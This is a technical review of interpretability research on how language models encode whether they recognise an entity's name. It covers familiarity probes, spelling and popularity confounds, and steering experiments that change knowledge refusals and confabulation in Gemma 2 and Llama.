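*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) supports the idea that fine-tuning can hide facts without erasing them. The researchers pretrained a transformer on two separate sets of facts, then fine-tuned it only on new facts. When the answers to the new facts overlapped with those of one old set, recall of the other old set collapsed and later recovered. The model never saw that set again, so it must have retained some knowledge of it. With further training, however, the old facts slowly eroded.

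The length of training may also have affected the gain of 0.16 on the chosen entities. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that when a small Llama model was trained with LoRA on documents about entities, its factual recall peaked after three to five passes through the data and then collapsed. Gottesman and Geva trained for 100 passes on far less text, so a shorter run might have taught their model more.

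The hidden facts make hallucinations harder to predict. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes the false answers a model gives after fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts to its forgetting older facts. If those older facts remain in the vector at the name, as they apparently did in LLaMA 2, KEEN would give a high score to an entity about which the model now gives mostly wrong answers.

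### Entity-level estimates after KEEN

Separating real names from invented ones is easier than estimating a model's accuracy about an entity. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, trained linear probes at the final entity token in Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Another model invented names to match the backgrounds of the real ones, such as an Australian-sounding name for an Australian cyclist. A check on a sample showed that the invented names were almost absent from Pythia's training data. In models with more than 2 billion parameters, the probes' AUROC was above 0.90. KEEN's correlation of 0.64 in Pythia 12B corresponds to about 0.72 on the same scale, for ranking pairs of real entities by accuracy.

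Srinivas and colleagues also tested whether this difference affects the models' answers. A model that doesn't know where a cyclist was born could give a vaguer answer, such as "a region in his country". The Pythia models overwhelmingly preferred specific answers, even for invented names and even when a correct generic answer was available. This is a clear case of a signal that can be read from a model but hardly affects its output, although these models had no chat training and so had little reason to learn to give vaguer answers.

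In other settings, what a model writes does depend on how much it has learned about someone. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (2025) fine-tuned models on diaries with varying numbers of entries and then asked for every entry by one diarist. Large enough models recalled the right number of entries. The study did not examine activations, so it does not show whether the amount is already available at the last token of the diarist's name.

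Gottesman and Geva suggested using KEEN, among other uses, to decide where a model needs more training. Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models*, pursued this goal without reading activations. They asked models whether individual facts were true and averaged the answers to give each entity a score. Entities directly linked in a knowledge graph tended to have similar scores, so a neural network trained on the graph could estimate scores for entities they had not yet asked about.

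Sahu and colleagues then chose 4,000 facts for fine-tuning, favouring entities with low estimates. On average, 61.2 per cent of the chosen facts were new to the model, against 54.4 per cent with random selection. After fine-tuning, the models recognised 67.7 per cent of held-out facts, against 60.5 per cent with random selection. These gains are modest. The statements used for scoring came from the knowledge graph and were meant to be true, so a model that tends to answer "True" would look knowledgeable about everything.

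Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, studied individual facts rather than entities. They wrote each fact as a sentence, passed it through a separate text-embedding model and trained a linear layer to predict whether a given language model would accept it. For Llama 3.1 8B and facts from one knowledge graph, the best embedding had an AUROC of 0.81, while a baseline using Llama's own hidden states had 0.61. On a second graph, the best embedding had an AUROC of only 0.69. Because the method needs the answer as part of its input, it can be used to find gaps in a model's coverage of a database, but not to warn users about a question whose answer they don't have.

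### One score for every question

A model can recognise an entity through one fact but not know another. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measures recognition by asking one open-ended question about each entity and giving credit for any specific fact, because a fixed question may ask for a fact the model doesn't know. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a Polish family of models, the models recognised entities long before they could reliably state facts about them.

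KEEN averages over these differences. In an example from Gottesman and Geva, the probe might estimate that a model will be 55 per cent truthful about Napoleon, but it could not show that the model doesn't know which military academy he attended. Training the probe on more data would not remove this limit, because the model computes the vector at the name before it reads the question.

Pythia 12B answered eight of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, an accuracy of 0.67. KEEN gives one score per entity, so even a perfect score of 0.67 would be the same for all 12 questions, and its AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones would be 0.5.

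## Familiarity, popularity or spelling: what the signal measures

A probe may distinguish the Polish footballer Robert Lewandowski from an invented athlete called Roman Lewandowicz without measuring whether the model can state facts about Lewandowski. His name appears far more often in the training text and may take fewer tokens. Those tokens have probably occurred together many times, whereas the tokens of an invented name may never have occurred in that order. His name might also be familiar to the model even if the model cannot state a single correct fact about him. When an experiment compares very famous names with invented ones, any of these differences could contribute to an AUROC close to 1.0.

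The differences are hard to pull apart because they tend to occur together. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) measures how well a model predicts the tokens of a name $e$ on its own:

$$\mathrm{Fam}(e) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\log P(t_l \mid t_{<l})$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the name and $P$ is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. Across 22 models, the rank correlation between this score and the name's Wikipedia page views averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put the names in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated.) More popular names are thus usually more predictable strings of tokens.

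### How spelling affects the last token of a name

Spelling should matter most at the final entity token, because that is where the model combines the tokens of the name. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, gave Llama 2 7B real English words of two to four tokens, along with nonwords made by shuffling the tokens of real words. A simple classifier told the two apart with 89 per cent accuracy from the last token's vector in layer 13, but with only 61 per cent accuracy from the second-to-last token of longer words. It also mistook some rare real words, such as "Unitarianism", for nonwords. A probe at the last token of an obscure surname might likewise detect only that the tokens don't form a word the model recognises.

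Language models start merging the pieces of a word in very early layers. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split English words that are normally single tokens in two. When they split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 7B predicted nearly the same next words as for the intact word. When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft", apparently because it treated the "d" as the start of a new word. A single direction in the early layers predicted whether the merge would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 in running text. These were common words, so the figures don't carry over directly to surnames, but the results show that early layers contain a strong signal unrelated to stored facts.

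The vector at the end of a name also keeps a clear trace of the last token. According to *Tokenized SAEs* (2025), vectors in the residual stream stay very similar to those of single tokens at every layer, and the final token's own vector is often among the closest. An invented name that ends in an unusual token could therefore have an unusual vector because of that token alone. Entities that appear more often in training also tend to produce longer vectors, according to a finding by Kang and colleagues (2024) cited in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025).

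Pairs such as "Yellow Submarine" and "Turquoise Submarine" control for the last token but not for frequency, because "Yellow Submarine" is a much more common phrase.

### Obscure real names as a control

Comparing famous names with obscure real ones removes invented spellings from the comparison. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* does this with four Bielik models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Grzegorz Brzezinka compiled 42 well-known names, 42 obscure real ones and 42 fabricated ones in each of four domains: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. The well-known names include Chopin and Warsaw, the obscure ones include lower-league athletes and small villages, and the fabricated ones follow the normal patterns of Polish names. Each of the 504 prompts asks in Polish for one sentence on who or what the name refers to. The labels reflect presumed fame, whereas Ferrando and colleagues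 sorted names by checking what the model could recall.

Brzezinka recorded activations at the final entity token and the final prompt token. The paper describes the separation at the final entity token as nominally higher but gives no figures for it, and all of its main results come from the final prompt token. Brzezinka chose the later position because a rare string can produce unusual activations at the name whether or not the model has learned anything about the entity. By the final prompt token, the model has processed several more tokens that are the same for every name in the domain.

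Measuring the signal at the final prompt token reduces the influence of spelling but does not remove it, since attention can carry spelling information forward. Also, the vector at that position may already reflect the answer the model is about to give, so a high AUROC there is weaker evidence about what the model had computed by the last token of the name.

### Measuring how concentrated the activity is

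Besides a linear probe, Brzezinka used two measures of how activity is spread across the neurons of an MLP. The idea is that a known name should strongly activate a small number of neurons, while an unknown one should produce weaker activity across many. For the activations $a_i$ in one layer at the chosen token, the measures are:

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \mathrm{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

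Here $p_i$ is neuron $i$'s share of the total squared activation. IPR stands for inverse participation ratio, and $1/\mathrm{IPR}$ is roughly the number of effectively active neurons. $S$ is the entropy of the shares, which the paper calls spectral entropy. Activity concentrated in a few neurons gives a high IPR and a low $S$.

Suppose a layer had only four neurons. If all four had an activation of 1, each would have a 0.25 share of the total squared activation. The IPR would be 0.25, which corresponds to four active neurons, and the entropy would be 1.39. With activations of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the strongest neuron would have a share of 0.75. The IPR would rise to 0.58, or about 1.7 active neurons, and the entropy would fall to 0.84.

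Some neurons in language models have enormous activations on almost any text, and these could dominate both measures. Brzezinka therefore capped activations at the 99th percentile. With this cap, the best layer's entropy in the 1.5B model had an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.89 to 0.91 under the other three settings tried. That best layer was layer 22, where a cap at the 95th percentile lowered the AUROC to 0.509. The signal doesn't depend on one particular cap, but the choice of cap can change the result at a given layer.

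The formulas need no labels, which would make them easy to use as a detector. However, Brzezinka used the labels to pick the best layer and the better of the two measures. If a measure ranked the names the wrong way round, Brzezinka reported 1 minus the AUROC, so no result can fall below 0.5.

Other summaries of the same forward pass gave mixed results in distinguishing known athletes from fabricated ones. The entropy of the attention weights had AUROCs from 0.84 to 0.99. No small group of attention heads was responsible, since only one or two heads ranked among the best 20 in all four domains. Effective rank, which measures how many independent directions the vectors across the whole prompt occupy, had AUROCs from 0.67 to 0.94 with no clear trend. The linear probe reached 0.99 or higher in all four models.

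### Allowing for the choice of layer

The Bielik models have between 32 and 60 layers. With only 42 names in each group, some layer will usually separate them fairly well by luck. To find out how well, Brzezinka shuffled the labels, computed the AUROC of both dispersion measures at every layer, kept the highest and repeated this 10,000 times. For the probe, Brzezinka used 1,000 shuffles.

With shuffled labels, the best AUROC across layers averaged about 0.65. Its 95th percentile was 0.70 to 0.72 for the dispersion measures and 0.72 to 0.74 for the probe, depending on the model. For a single layer chosen in advance, the 95th percentile would be only about 0.62. A reported AUROC of 0.65 from the best of many layers would therefore not be evidence of a signal.

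No shuffled set of labels gave results as strong as the true labels. Brzezinka also chose the layer and measure on a random half of the names and tested them on the other half, repeating this 200 times. The average AUROC on the test half was 0.93 to 0.97 for dispersion and 0.98 to 0.99 for the probe.

### What the obscure names reveal

The table gives results for the athletes at the final prompt token. The three middle columns show the AUROC of the better dispersion measure at its best layer. The last column shows how well token count alone separates known from fabricated names.

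| Bielik model | Known v. fabricated | Known v. obscure real | Obscure real v. fabricated | Token count, known v. fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0.699 | 0.681 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.741 | 0.681 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.824 | 0.612 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.806 | 0.612 |

The signal separates known names from obscure ones, which is the strongest evidence that it does not merely detect invented spellings. This evidence is clearest in the 7B and 11B models, where token count alone distinguishes the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.518. The two smaller models use a different tokenizer, which splits the obscure athletes' names into 3.98 tokens on average and the known ones into 3.19. Token count alone then scores 0.694, so length may contribute a little to these models' results, but it falls far short of explaining an AUROC of 0.99.

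If the measures reflected familiarity alone, they should not separate obscure from fabricated names, because the models know next to nothing about either. The AUROC should then be about 0.5 for a layer chosen in advance. The reported values of 0.70 to 0.82 come from the best layer, so they should be compared with the results for shuffled labels instead. Brzezinka computed those floors for known and fabricated names, but they should also apply here because the groups are the same size. The 0.699 in the 1.5B model is about what luck could produce, and the 0.741 in the 4.5B model is not far above its floor.

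The differences in the two larger models are harder to dismiss. Token count explains part of them, with an AUROC of 0.638. The linear probe scored between 0.82 and 0.91 across the four models, clearly above its own floor. The activations do distinguish a real village or lower-league athlete from an invented one. This could be due to spelling, or the models may have learned a little about some of the obscure names.

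Brzezinka treats 0.70 to 0.82 as an upper bound on what spelling contributes when known names are compared with fabricated ones. That bound is probably too low, because famous names can differ from invented ones in ways that obscure names do not. For example, a tokenizer tends to give frequent strings their own tokens. In the smaller models' tokenizer, the names of some major Polish cities are single tokens, which no invented city name could be.

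The other domains provide better evidence that length does not explain the signal. For writers and musicians, token count distinguishes known from fabricated names about as well as chance (AUROC 0.50 to 0.51), while the dispersion measures score between 0.946 and 0.984.

Brzezinka ran the same Polish names through two Gemma-4 models, which had no special Polish training. Known cities and writers were still easy to separate from fabricated ones, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 1.00. For athletes and musicians, many of whom are famous mainly in Poland, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.87. The names were spelled identically for both model families, so spelling alone does not easily explain the drop, although Gemma's tokenizer may split the names differently. Galeone and colleagues found a single attention head in Gemma 2 2B that separated common from obscure real entities with an AUROC of 0.993,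 which also suggests that the distinction is not just between real and invented names.

### Transfer to other entities and other questions

A probe that had only learned to spot particular name fragments should do badly on a new kind of entity. Brzezinka trained probes on one domain and tested them on another, again at the final prompt token. The average AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99, depending on the model. When probes were transferred between athletes, writers and musicians, it was at least 0.985.

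The large drops all involved cities. Probes trained on cities scored 0.637 on athletes in the 7B model and 0.652 on musicians in the 11B model. Polish uses different words to ask who a person is ("Kim jest") and what a place is ("Czym jest"), so the city prompts differed in wording as well as subject. Brzezinka therefore repeated the test for cities and writers with a question that suits both, "Co wiesz o" ("What do you know about").

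With matched wording, probes trained on writers separated known from fabricated cities almost perfectly in all four models, but probes trained on cities and tested on writers scored only about 0.82 in the two largest. The wording had evidently caused the loss from writers to cities, but not all of the loss from cities to writers. Brzezinka suggests, without having tested it, that probes trained on cities generalise poorly because the vectors for places vary less. The question words come before the name in these prompts, so they could also affect a reading at the final entity token.

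Changing the language of the question had little effect on the probes. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, used the same Polish names but replaced "Kim jest" with "Who is". In six Bielik and Gemma-4 models, probes trained on questions in one language and tested on the other kept 96 to 101 per cent of their AUROC for distinguishing known names from fabricated ones, and 92 to 100 per cent for distinguishing known names from obscure ones.

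Those probes were tested on names that were also in their training data. On unseen names, the Bielik probes kept 98 to 100 per cent of their within-language AUROC, but the Gemma-4 probes kept only 74 to 93 per cent. These percentages understate the loss, because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. For example, a probe that scored 0.90 within one language and kept 74 per cent of that would score 0.67, losing more than half of its advantage over guessing.

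Transfer between languages shows that the readout doesn't depend much on the question's wording. It can't rule out an effect of spelling, since the name was the same in both languages. Transfer between domains is a better test of spelling, but an unusual sequence of letters may affect the model in much the same way in a footballer's name as in a composer's.

### Whether the score rises with popularity

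Comparing household names with unknown ones can't show whether the signal is a matter of degree. For the graded study, Brzezinka collected 300 real entities in each of the same four domains and divided them into ten equal bands by their page views on Polish Wikipedia over 12 months. Brzezinka also added 60 fabricated names per domain, chosen so that token counts would hardly distinguish them from the real ones, for a total of 1,440 entities.

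The study covers twelve models from four families: Bielik, Gemma-4, PLLuM (existing models trained further on Polish text) and Qwen3 (a multilingual family from Alibaba). For each model, Brzezinka trained a probe at the final prompt token to distinguish names in the three highest popularity bands from fabricated names. Brzezinka then asked whether the probe's score rises with page views among the real names.

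| Family | Models | Rank correlation of probe score with page views | AUROC for real v. fabricated, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | 4 | 0.35 to 0.57 | 0.934 |
| PLLuM | 3 | 0.28 to 0.36 | 0.903 |
| Gemma-4 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.871 |
| Qwen3 | 3 | about 0 to 0.11 | 0.859 |

In Bielik 11B, the score rises with popularity across the whole range. An earlier pilot found an average correlation of 0.75, but it used only the extreme groups from the first study, and leaving out moderately famous names probably made the relationship look stronger than it is.

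The correlation depends more on a model's exposure to Polish than on its size. It is 0.11 for Qwen3 14B and 0.35 for Bielik 1.5B, which is about a tenth the size. But models within a family share much of their training, so this comparison is closer to four independent cases than twelve.

The comparisons before and after Polish training are more persuasive. PLLuM 12B was trained from Mistral NeMo 12B, and the correlation rose from 0.102 to 0.277. PLLuM 8B was trained from Llama 3.1 8B, and the correlation rose from 0.193 to 0.359. Architecture, size and tokenizer are the same within each pair, so both models receive the same tokens for every name, and spelling alone cannot explain the increase. The PLLuM models also went through separate instruction tuning, so the additional Polish text may not account for all of it.

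A high AUROC for separating real from fabricated names doesn't show that a probe measures familiarity. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3, the least popular real names score almost as high as famous ones. If the probes measured familiarity, these names should score about as low as invented ones, because both are rare or absent in the training data. The probes seem to detect something that all real names share, and natural spelling is an obvious candidate.

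The choice of training examples may partly explain this. In the first study, a probe trained on known and obscure names in Gemma-4 12B had an average AUROC of 0.94. The vector therefore contained information about fame, but a probe trained to separate known names from fabricated ones doesn't need that information if spelling is enough to tell them apart.

### How much spelling alone can achieve

Brzezinka tested the spelling explanation by training a classifier on short sequences of letters from the names, without access to a language model. It separated real from fabricated names with an AUROC of 0.786, while length and token count reached at most 0.61. The probes in the largest models scored 0.859 to 0.934, which is 0.07 to 0.15 above the spelling classifier and 0.36 to 0.43 above chance.

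Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, argues for making this kind of comparison routine. Kazei probes small models at the final prompt token and compares each probe with four classifiers that use only the text of the question or simple facts about it, such as its subject area. Kazei counts only the probe's margin over the best of these classifiers as evidence about the model's internal state.

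By that standard, the probes in the graded study still perform better, but a classifier using only spelling may be able to score above 0.786. That figure comes from one simple classifier trained on a modest number of names, although Brzezinka calls it a ceiling. A language model is trained on billions of words and could be far better at recognizing whether a Polish surname sounds real, even if the person never appeared in its training data. The probability the model assigns to the name's tokens would be a tougher baseline because it draws on the same training. It would also partly measure real familiarity, since a model familiar with Robert Lewandowski will predict "Lewandowski" after "Robert".

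### Popularity, frequency and stored facts

Page views are only a proxy for how often a name appeared in a model's training data. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, could check this directly because OLMo, a family of open models, has a public training corpus. They counted mentions of 2,000 entities in the corpus, which contains 7.4 trillion tokens. They sampled entities of five types, including people, places and organisations, and used the 200 least and 200 most frequent of each type.

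The average rank correlation between mentions and page views was 0.76, but it was 0.10 among the rarest entities and nearly zero for rare people. The overall figure is also inflated because the design leaves out the middle of the range. A weak correlation between a probe's score and page views for obscure entities may therefore be weak evidence about the probe. In the graded study, the lowest band includes pages that nobody viewed, and page views can't rank those pages against each other.

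OLMo's own judgements of popularity matched mention counts somewhat better than page views did. When Mozafari and colleagues asked the 32B model which of two entities was more popular, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with mentions overall and 0.31 among the rarest entities. The model had evidently retained some information about frequency that page views miss. The researchers studied the model's answers and not its activations, so the result doesn't show where that information is stored or whether it is available at the last token of a name.

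Frequency of mention is still not the same as knowledge. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined how models get from a name to a related fact, such as from John Lennon to the Beatles. For some relations, a single linear formula closely approximates everything the model does in between:

$$o \approx W s + b$$

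Here $s$ is the vector at the subject's name in a middle layer, and $o$ is the vector from which the model predicts the answer. Merullo and colleagues estimated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples of each relation. They used the formula to edit the vector at a name, for example to make the model say Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. The share of edits that worked shows how well the formula captures the relation.

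They compared this share with counts from the training text of two OLMo models. The share correlated more strongly with how often the subject and answer appeared together (0.82) than with how often the subject (0.66) or the answer (0.59) appeared. For the two larger models tested, the formula worked almost perfectly on relations whose pairs appeared together more than about 1,000 to 2,000 times on average. For OLMo 1B, the threshold was about 4,000 times. These thresholds held early in training as well as at the end.

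The link is strong enough that Merullo and colleagues could use how well the formula fits to estimate how often an answer such as "The Beatles" appeared in the training text. About 70 per cent of their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, but some were much further off. The estimate for Boötes, the constellation that contains the star Arcturus, was 346 times too high.

These correlations concern averages for whole relations, so they don't directly explain why a familiarity score is high for one name and low for another. They show that how often a name appears and how often it appears with a particular fact have different effects on a model. A model can also know a fact without the simple structure that frequent facts acquire. OLMo 7B named stars' constellations with 84 per cent accuracy, even though a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on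 average and the formula worked for just 44 per cent of these pairs.

A name can also appear often in the training text without the model learning much about who or what it refers to. The smallest model in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* recognised the known athletes but could not answer consistently and correctly about any of the 42. In the graded study, however, the probe's score helped predict errors in Bielik 11B and Qwen3 14B even after controlling for page views, so it isn't just a measure of popularity. A more direct test could use OLMo's public training data to compare names that appear equally often but alongside different numbers of facts.

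## What changing the signal does to attention, refusal and confabulation

To test whether the information a probe reads at a name affects the answer, researchers change the vector there and look at what the model writes. Such an experiment might show that adding a direction changes the model's behaviour, that removing it does, or that the model relies on it in normal operation, and these findings are easy to confuse.

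If a large push along an "unknown name" direction makes a model decline to name Michael Jordan's team, the push may have moved the vector further than any real name would, causing the refusal through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Removing a direction is a better test of whether the model relies on it, but a null result can mislead because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Che and Li therefore test for reliance using only values that the model itself produces on ordinary questions. Most of the earlier steering experiments lacked this restriction.

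### Attention to the name

Ferrando and colleagues used activation patching to trace the route from name to answer in Gemma 2. They ran the model on a question about a known player and stored its internal vectors. They then ran it on the same question about an unknown player, replacing one vector with its stored counterpart. If the model's answer is "Lakers" for the known player and "Warriors" for the unknown one, the effect of the replacement is

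$$\frac{[\mathrm{logit}(\text{Lakers}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{Warriors})]_{\text{unknown player, patched}}}{[\mathrm{logit}(\text{Lakers}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{Warriors})]_{\text{known player}}}$$

A logit is the score the model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. A value of 1 means replacing this one vector fully restored the preference for "Lakers".

Two attention heads in Gemma 2 2B, head 5 in layer 18 (L18H5) and head 3 in layer 20 (L20H3), stood out across entity types. Both move attributes from the name to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, L18H5 promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, and L20H3 promotes "NBA" and "basketball". Both heads attend more to the last token of a name when the name is known. A head can copy only from positions it attends to, so with less attention to the name, fewer attributes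 reach the answer.

A direction at the name can affect this because attention depends on a match between two vectors. The position doing the reading supplies a query $q$, and the name supplies a key, which the head computes from the name's vector $x$ with a matrix $W_K$. Leaving aside normalisation and token positions, the score is

$$s = \frac{q \cdot W_K x}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $m$ is the length of the key. Adding $\alpha d$ to $x$ changes the score by $\alpha\, q \cdot W_K d / \sqrt{m}$. Depending on the sign of $q \cdot W_K d$, the head then attends more or less to the name.

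Ferrando and colleagues added the directions of the two latents only at the final entity token. The unknown entity latent lowered attention to the name even for known entities, and the known entity latent raised attention to the names of unknown entities. They compared each latent with ten random ones at the same layer and strength, averaging over the heads in later layers. The table shows how many of the ten comparisons gave a statistically significant difference in the expected direction.

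| Model | Known latent raises attention | Unknown latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 10 |

The poor result in Gemma 2 9B may be specific to that latent, since the second-best unknown latent passed nine of the ten tests.

These results show that the latents can change attention, but not that they cause the natural difference in attention between known and unknown names. The heads may attend to a known player's vector because it also contains attributes such as "basketball". For a name the model has stored no facts about, lower attention might have little effect, since there is hardly anything to copy. It could matter more for a half-known name, where the head might fail to copy the one fact the model has stored.

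The latents also slightly affected the model's answers to questions about its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked questions such as "Are you sure you know the movie 12 Angry Men? Answer yes or no." and measured the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits. Gemma 2 2B was biased towards "Yes" even for unknown names. Adding the unknown latent at the end of a known name weakened that bias, and adding the known latent at the end of an unknown name strengthened it. The results in Gemma 2 9B were similar. They again edited only the name, so the effect must have started there.

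### Steering Gemma 2 and Llama towards refusal

To test refusal, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. They counted knowledge refusals by searching for common phrases, such as a statement that the model lacks access to real-time information. The unmodified model refused some questions about each type of entity. The researchers then steered at the final entity token and all the tokens that close the instruction, with a strength $\alpha$ of 400 to 550, about twice the length of the residual stream vector there.

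The unknown latent made the model refuse almost every question, while the known latent reduced refusals only slightly. This weak effect is a little surprising if familiar names switch refusal off, as circuit tracing suggests they do in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ferrando and colleagues also report the average result for ten random latents as a control.

To test removal, they changed the model's weights. For every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, they subtracted the part that writes along the unknown latent's direction $d$:

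$$W \leftarrow W - W d^{\top} d$$

Here $d$ is a row vector of length 1. If a layer would have added (3, 4) and $d$ were (1, 0), the edited layer would add (0, 4). After the edit, no layer can write along $d$ at any token. Refusals fell sharply, which suggests that knowledge refusal depends at least partly on this direction. However, the edit also removes whatever other latents write along $d$, since an autoencoder's directions are not all perpendicular.

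The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama chat model already refused most questions about unknown names, so Ferrando and colleagues also tested it on known ones. Steering with the unknown latent increased refusals and removing its direction reduced them, but steering with the known latent did not reduce them.

Their examples for one player, Leo Barnhorst, show how the response changes with steering strength. He is an unknown entity for Gemma 2 2B, and without steering the model confabulates Berlin as his birthplace.

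| Strength $\alpha$ | Response about Barnhorst's birthplace |
|---|---|
| 0 | Berlin, Germany |
| 100 | Germany |
| 200 to 300 | No access to personal details |
| 400 | No information found |
| 500 | Describes him as a professional soccer player |
| 600 | Unable to give details |
| 700 and above | Mostly broken text, often about a "Leo Barnhart" |

The response at a steering strength of 500 isn't a refusal, although 500 is within the range used in the main experiment. This is only one name, but it shows that stronger steering doesn't always make refusal more likely.

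Che and Li repeated the experiment on 400 questions about unknown entities, with $\alpha$ at 400. Another language model judged the responses, and its labels agreed well with those of two human annotators. Steering raised knowledge refusals from 33 to 79 per cent, with a rise of 42 to 52 percentage points for each type of entity. The original phrase search gave 92 per cent for the same steered responses, so at least 53 of the 400 contained a refusal phrase but were not labelled as refusals by the judge. The published effect is real, but the phrase search exaggerates it.

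### Why a base model's latents can steer a chat model

Ferrando and colleagues found their latents in the base version of Gemma 2, which only continues text, using autoencoders that Google had trained on its activations. Google then trained the chat version further, partly on examples that encourage it to refuse when it would otherwise hallucinate. Because a direction from the base model also controls the chat model's refusals, Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training reused an existing signal, in effect teaching the model to decline when "unknown name" is active. There would be no particular reason for that direction to control refusals if chat training had built a new detector for unfamiliar names.

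Chat training may plausibly have reused the base model's direction, and this would probably take less training than building a new detector. But the size of the intervention weakens the evidence for reuse. Chat training may instead have created a refusal mechanism that normally depends on a different signal and responds to the base model's direction only when that direction is extremely strong.

Galeone and colleagues argue on different grounds that the relevant geometry predates chat training. In Gemma 2 2B, they built one direction to detect fabricated entities and another to produce refusals. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.1197 in one version of the model and 0.1200 in the other. However, both directions came from the matrix that turns the final vector into scores for the next token, so the match may show only that chat training hardly changed that matrix.

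### Edits within the natural range

The question is then whether the unknown latent affects refusal at the values it normally takes. Che and Li worked out how far the published steering moves it. Before the threshold, the latent's reading is $w \cdot x + b$, so adding $\alpha d$ to the vector $x$ changes it by

$$\alpha\,(w \cdot d) \approx 400 \times 0.2825 = 113$$

Steering thus raised the median reading on unknown names from 4.8 to about 118, far above the highest unedited reading of 31.7.

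They then set the latent to fixed values at the final entity token only. The "natural" value was near the 95th percentile of the latent's usual range, and the "high" value was what the published steering reaches. The last row of the table uses a separate sample of 400 questions from the same pool.

| Edit | Tokens edited | Latent's value at the name | Knowledge refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural value | Final entity token | 15.5 | 37.0% → 38.5% |
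| High value | Final entity token | 117.8 | 37.0% → 49.0% |
| Published steering | From the name to the end of the prompt | About 118 | 33.0% → 79.0% |

The natural value had no clear effect, with a change of 1.5 points (95 per cent interval −1.2 to 4.2). When Che and Li edited the name alone, the high value added only 12 points, about a quarter of the 46 points from the published steering. Most of that steering effect therefore depends on also editing the tokens after the name, so it is poor evidence that the signal at the last token of the name controls refusal.

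The attention results are less open to the objection about natural values. Ferrando and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 100 in the Gemma models for the tests against random latents. In Gemma 2 2B, this adds about 28 to the unknown latent's reading. For most names, that would put the reading near the top of its natural range but not far beyond it.

Another experiment tests whether the known latent helps the model recall facts. Che and Li asked the same question with a common name and a rare one, such as *Battlefield Play4Free* and "BFP4F". Over 500 pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole vector at the final entity token from the common name to the rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while copying only the known latent's value lowered it by 0.2 points. The vector at the name carries what the model needs to answer, but this latent accounts for almost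 none of it. Any help the known latent gives recall by drawing attention to the name was too small to show up here.

#### Exchanging values between known and unknown names

Che and Li also paired questions about known and unknown names and exchanged the latent's values within each pair. They call it installation when they put the unknown name's value into the question about the known name, and removal when they do the reverse. They divide the change in refusals by the natural difference between the two groups:

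$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\text{rise in refusals on known names after the exchange}}{\text{natural difference in refusals}}$$

The score for removal uses the same formula, with the fall in refusals on unknown names as the numerator. A value of 1 would mean that the exchange transfers the whole difference. In a third test, called rescue, they edit an earlier layer so that an unknown name looks known, then restore the later signal to its natural value. The rescue score is the share of the lost refusals that comes back.

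They tested the two latents and a simpler direction, the difference between the average vectors for known and unknown names. All edits in the table are at the last token of the name.

| Signal | Model | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown latent | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not tested |
| Known latent | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not tested |
| Known–unknown direction | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
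| Known–unknown direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

In the 148 Gemma pairs, the model refused 41 more questions about unknown names than about known ones. Installing the unknown latent's value changed a net five of those 41 answers, and removing it changed three. None of the four results for the latents differs clearly from zero. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, but the results are evidence against these latents being the main cause of refusal.

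The results for the average direction are stronger and differ between the models. In Llama, giving known names the value that unknown names have along this direction produced 89 per cent of the natural difference in refusals. This is the best evidence that a realistic change at the last token of a name can make a model refuse. But removing the same signal from unknown names had almost no effect, perhaps because Llama holds information about unfamiliarity in several places, any of which is enough to produce a refusal.

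In Gemma, removing the direction eliminated 61 per cent of the difference, but installing it produced only 27 per cent. The direction seems to be necessary for many refusals but not enough on its own to cause them, so refusal must also depend on other information that known names don't supply.

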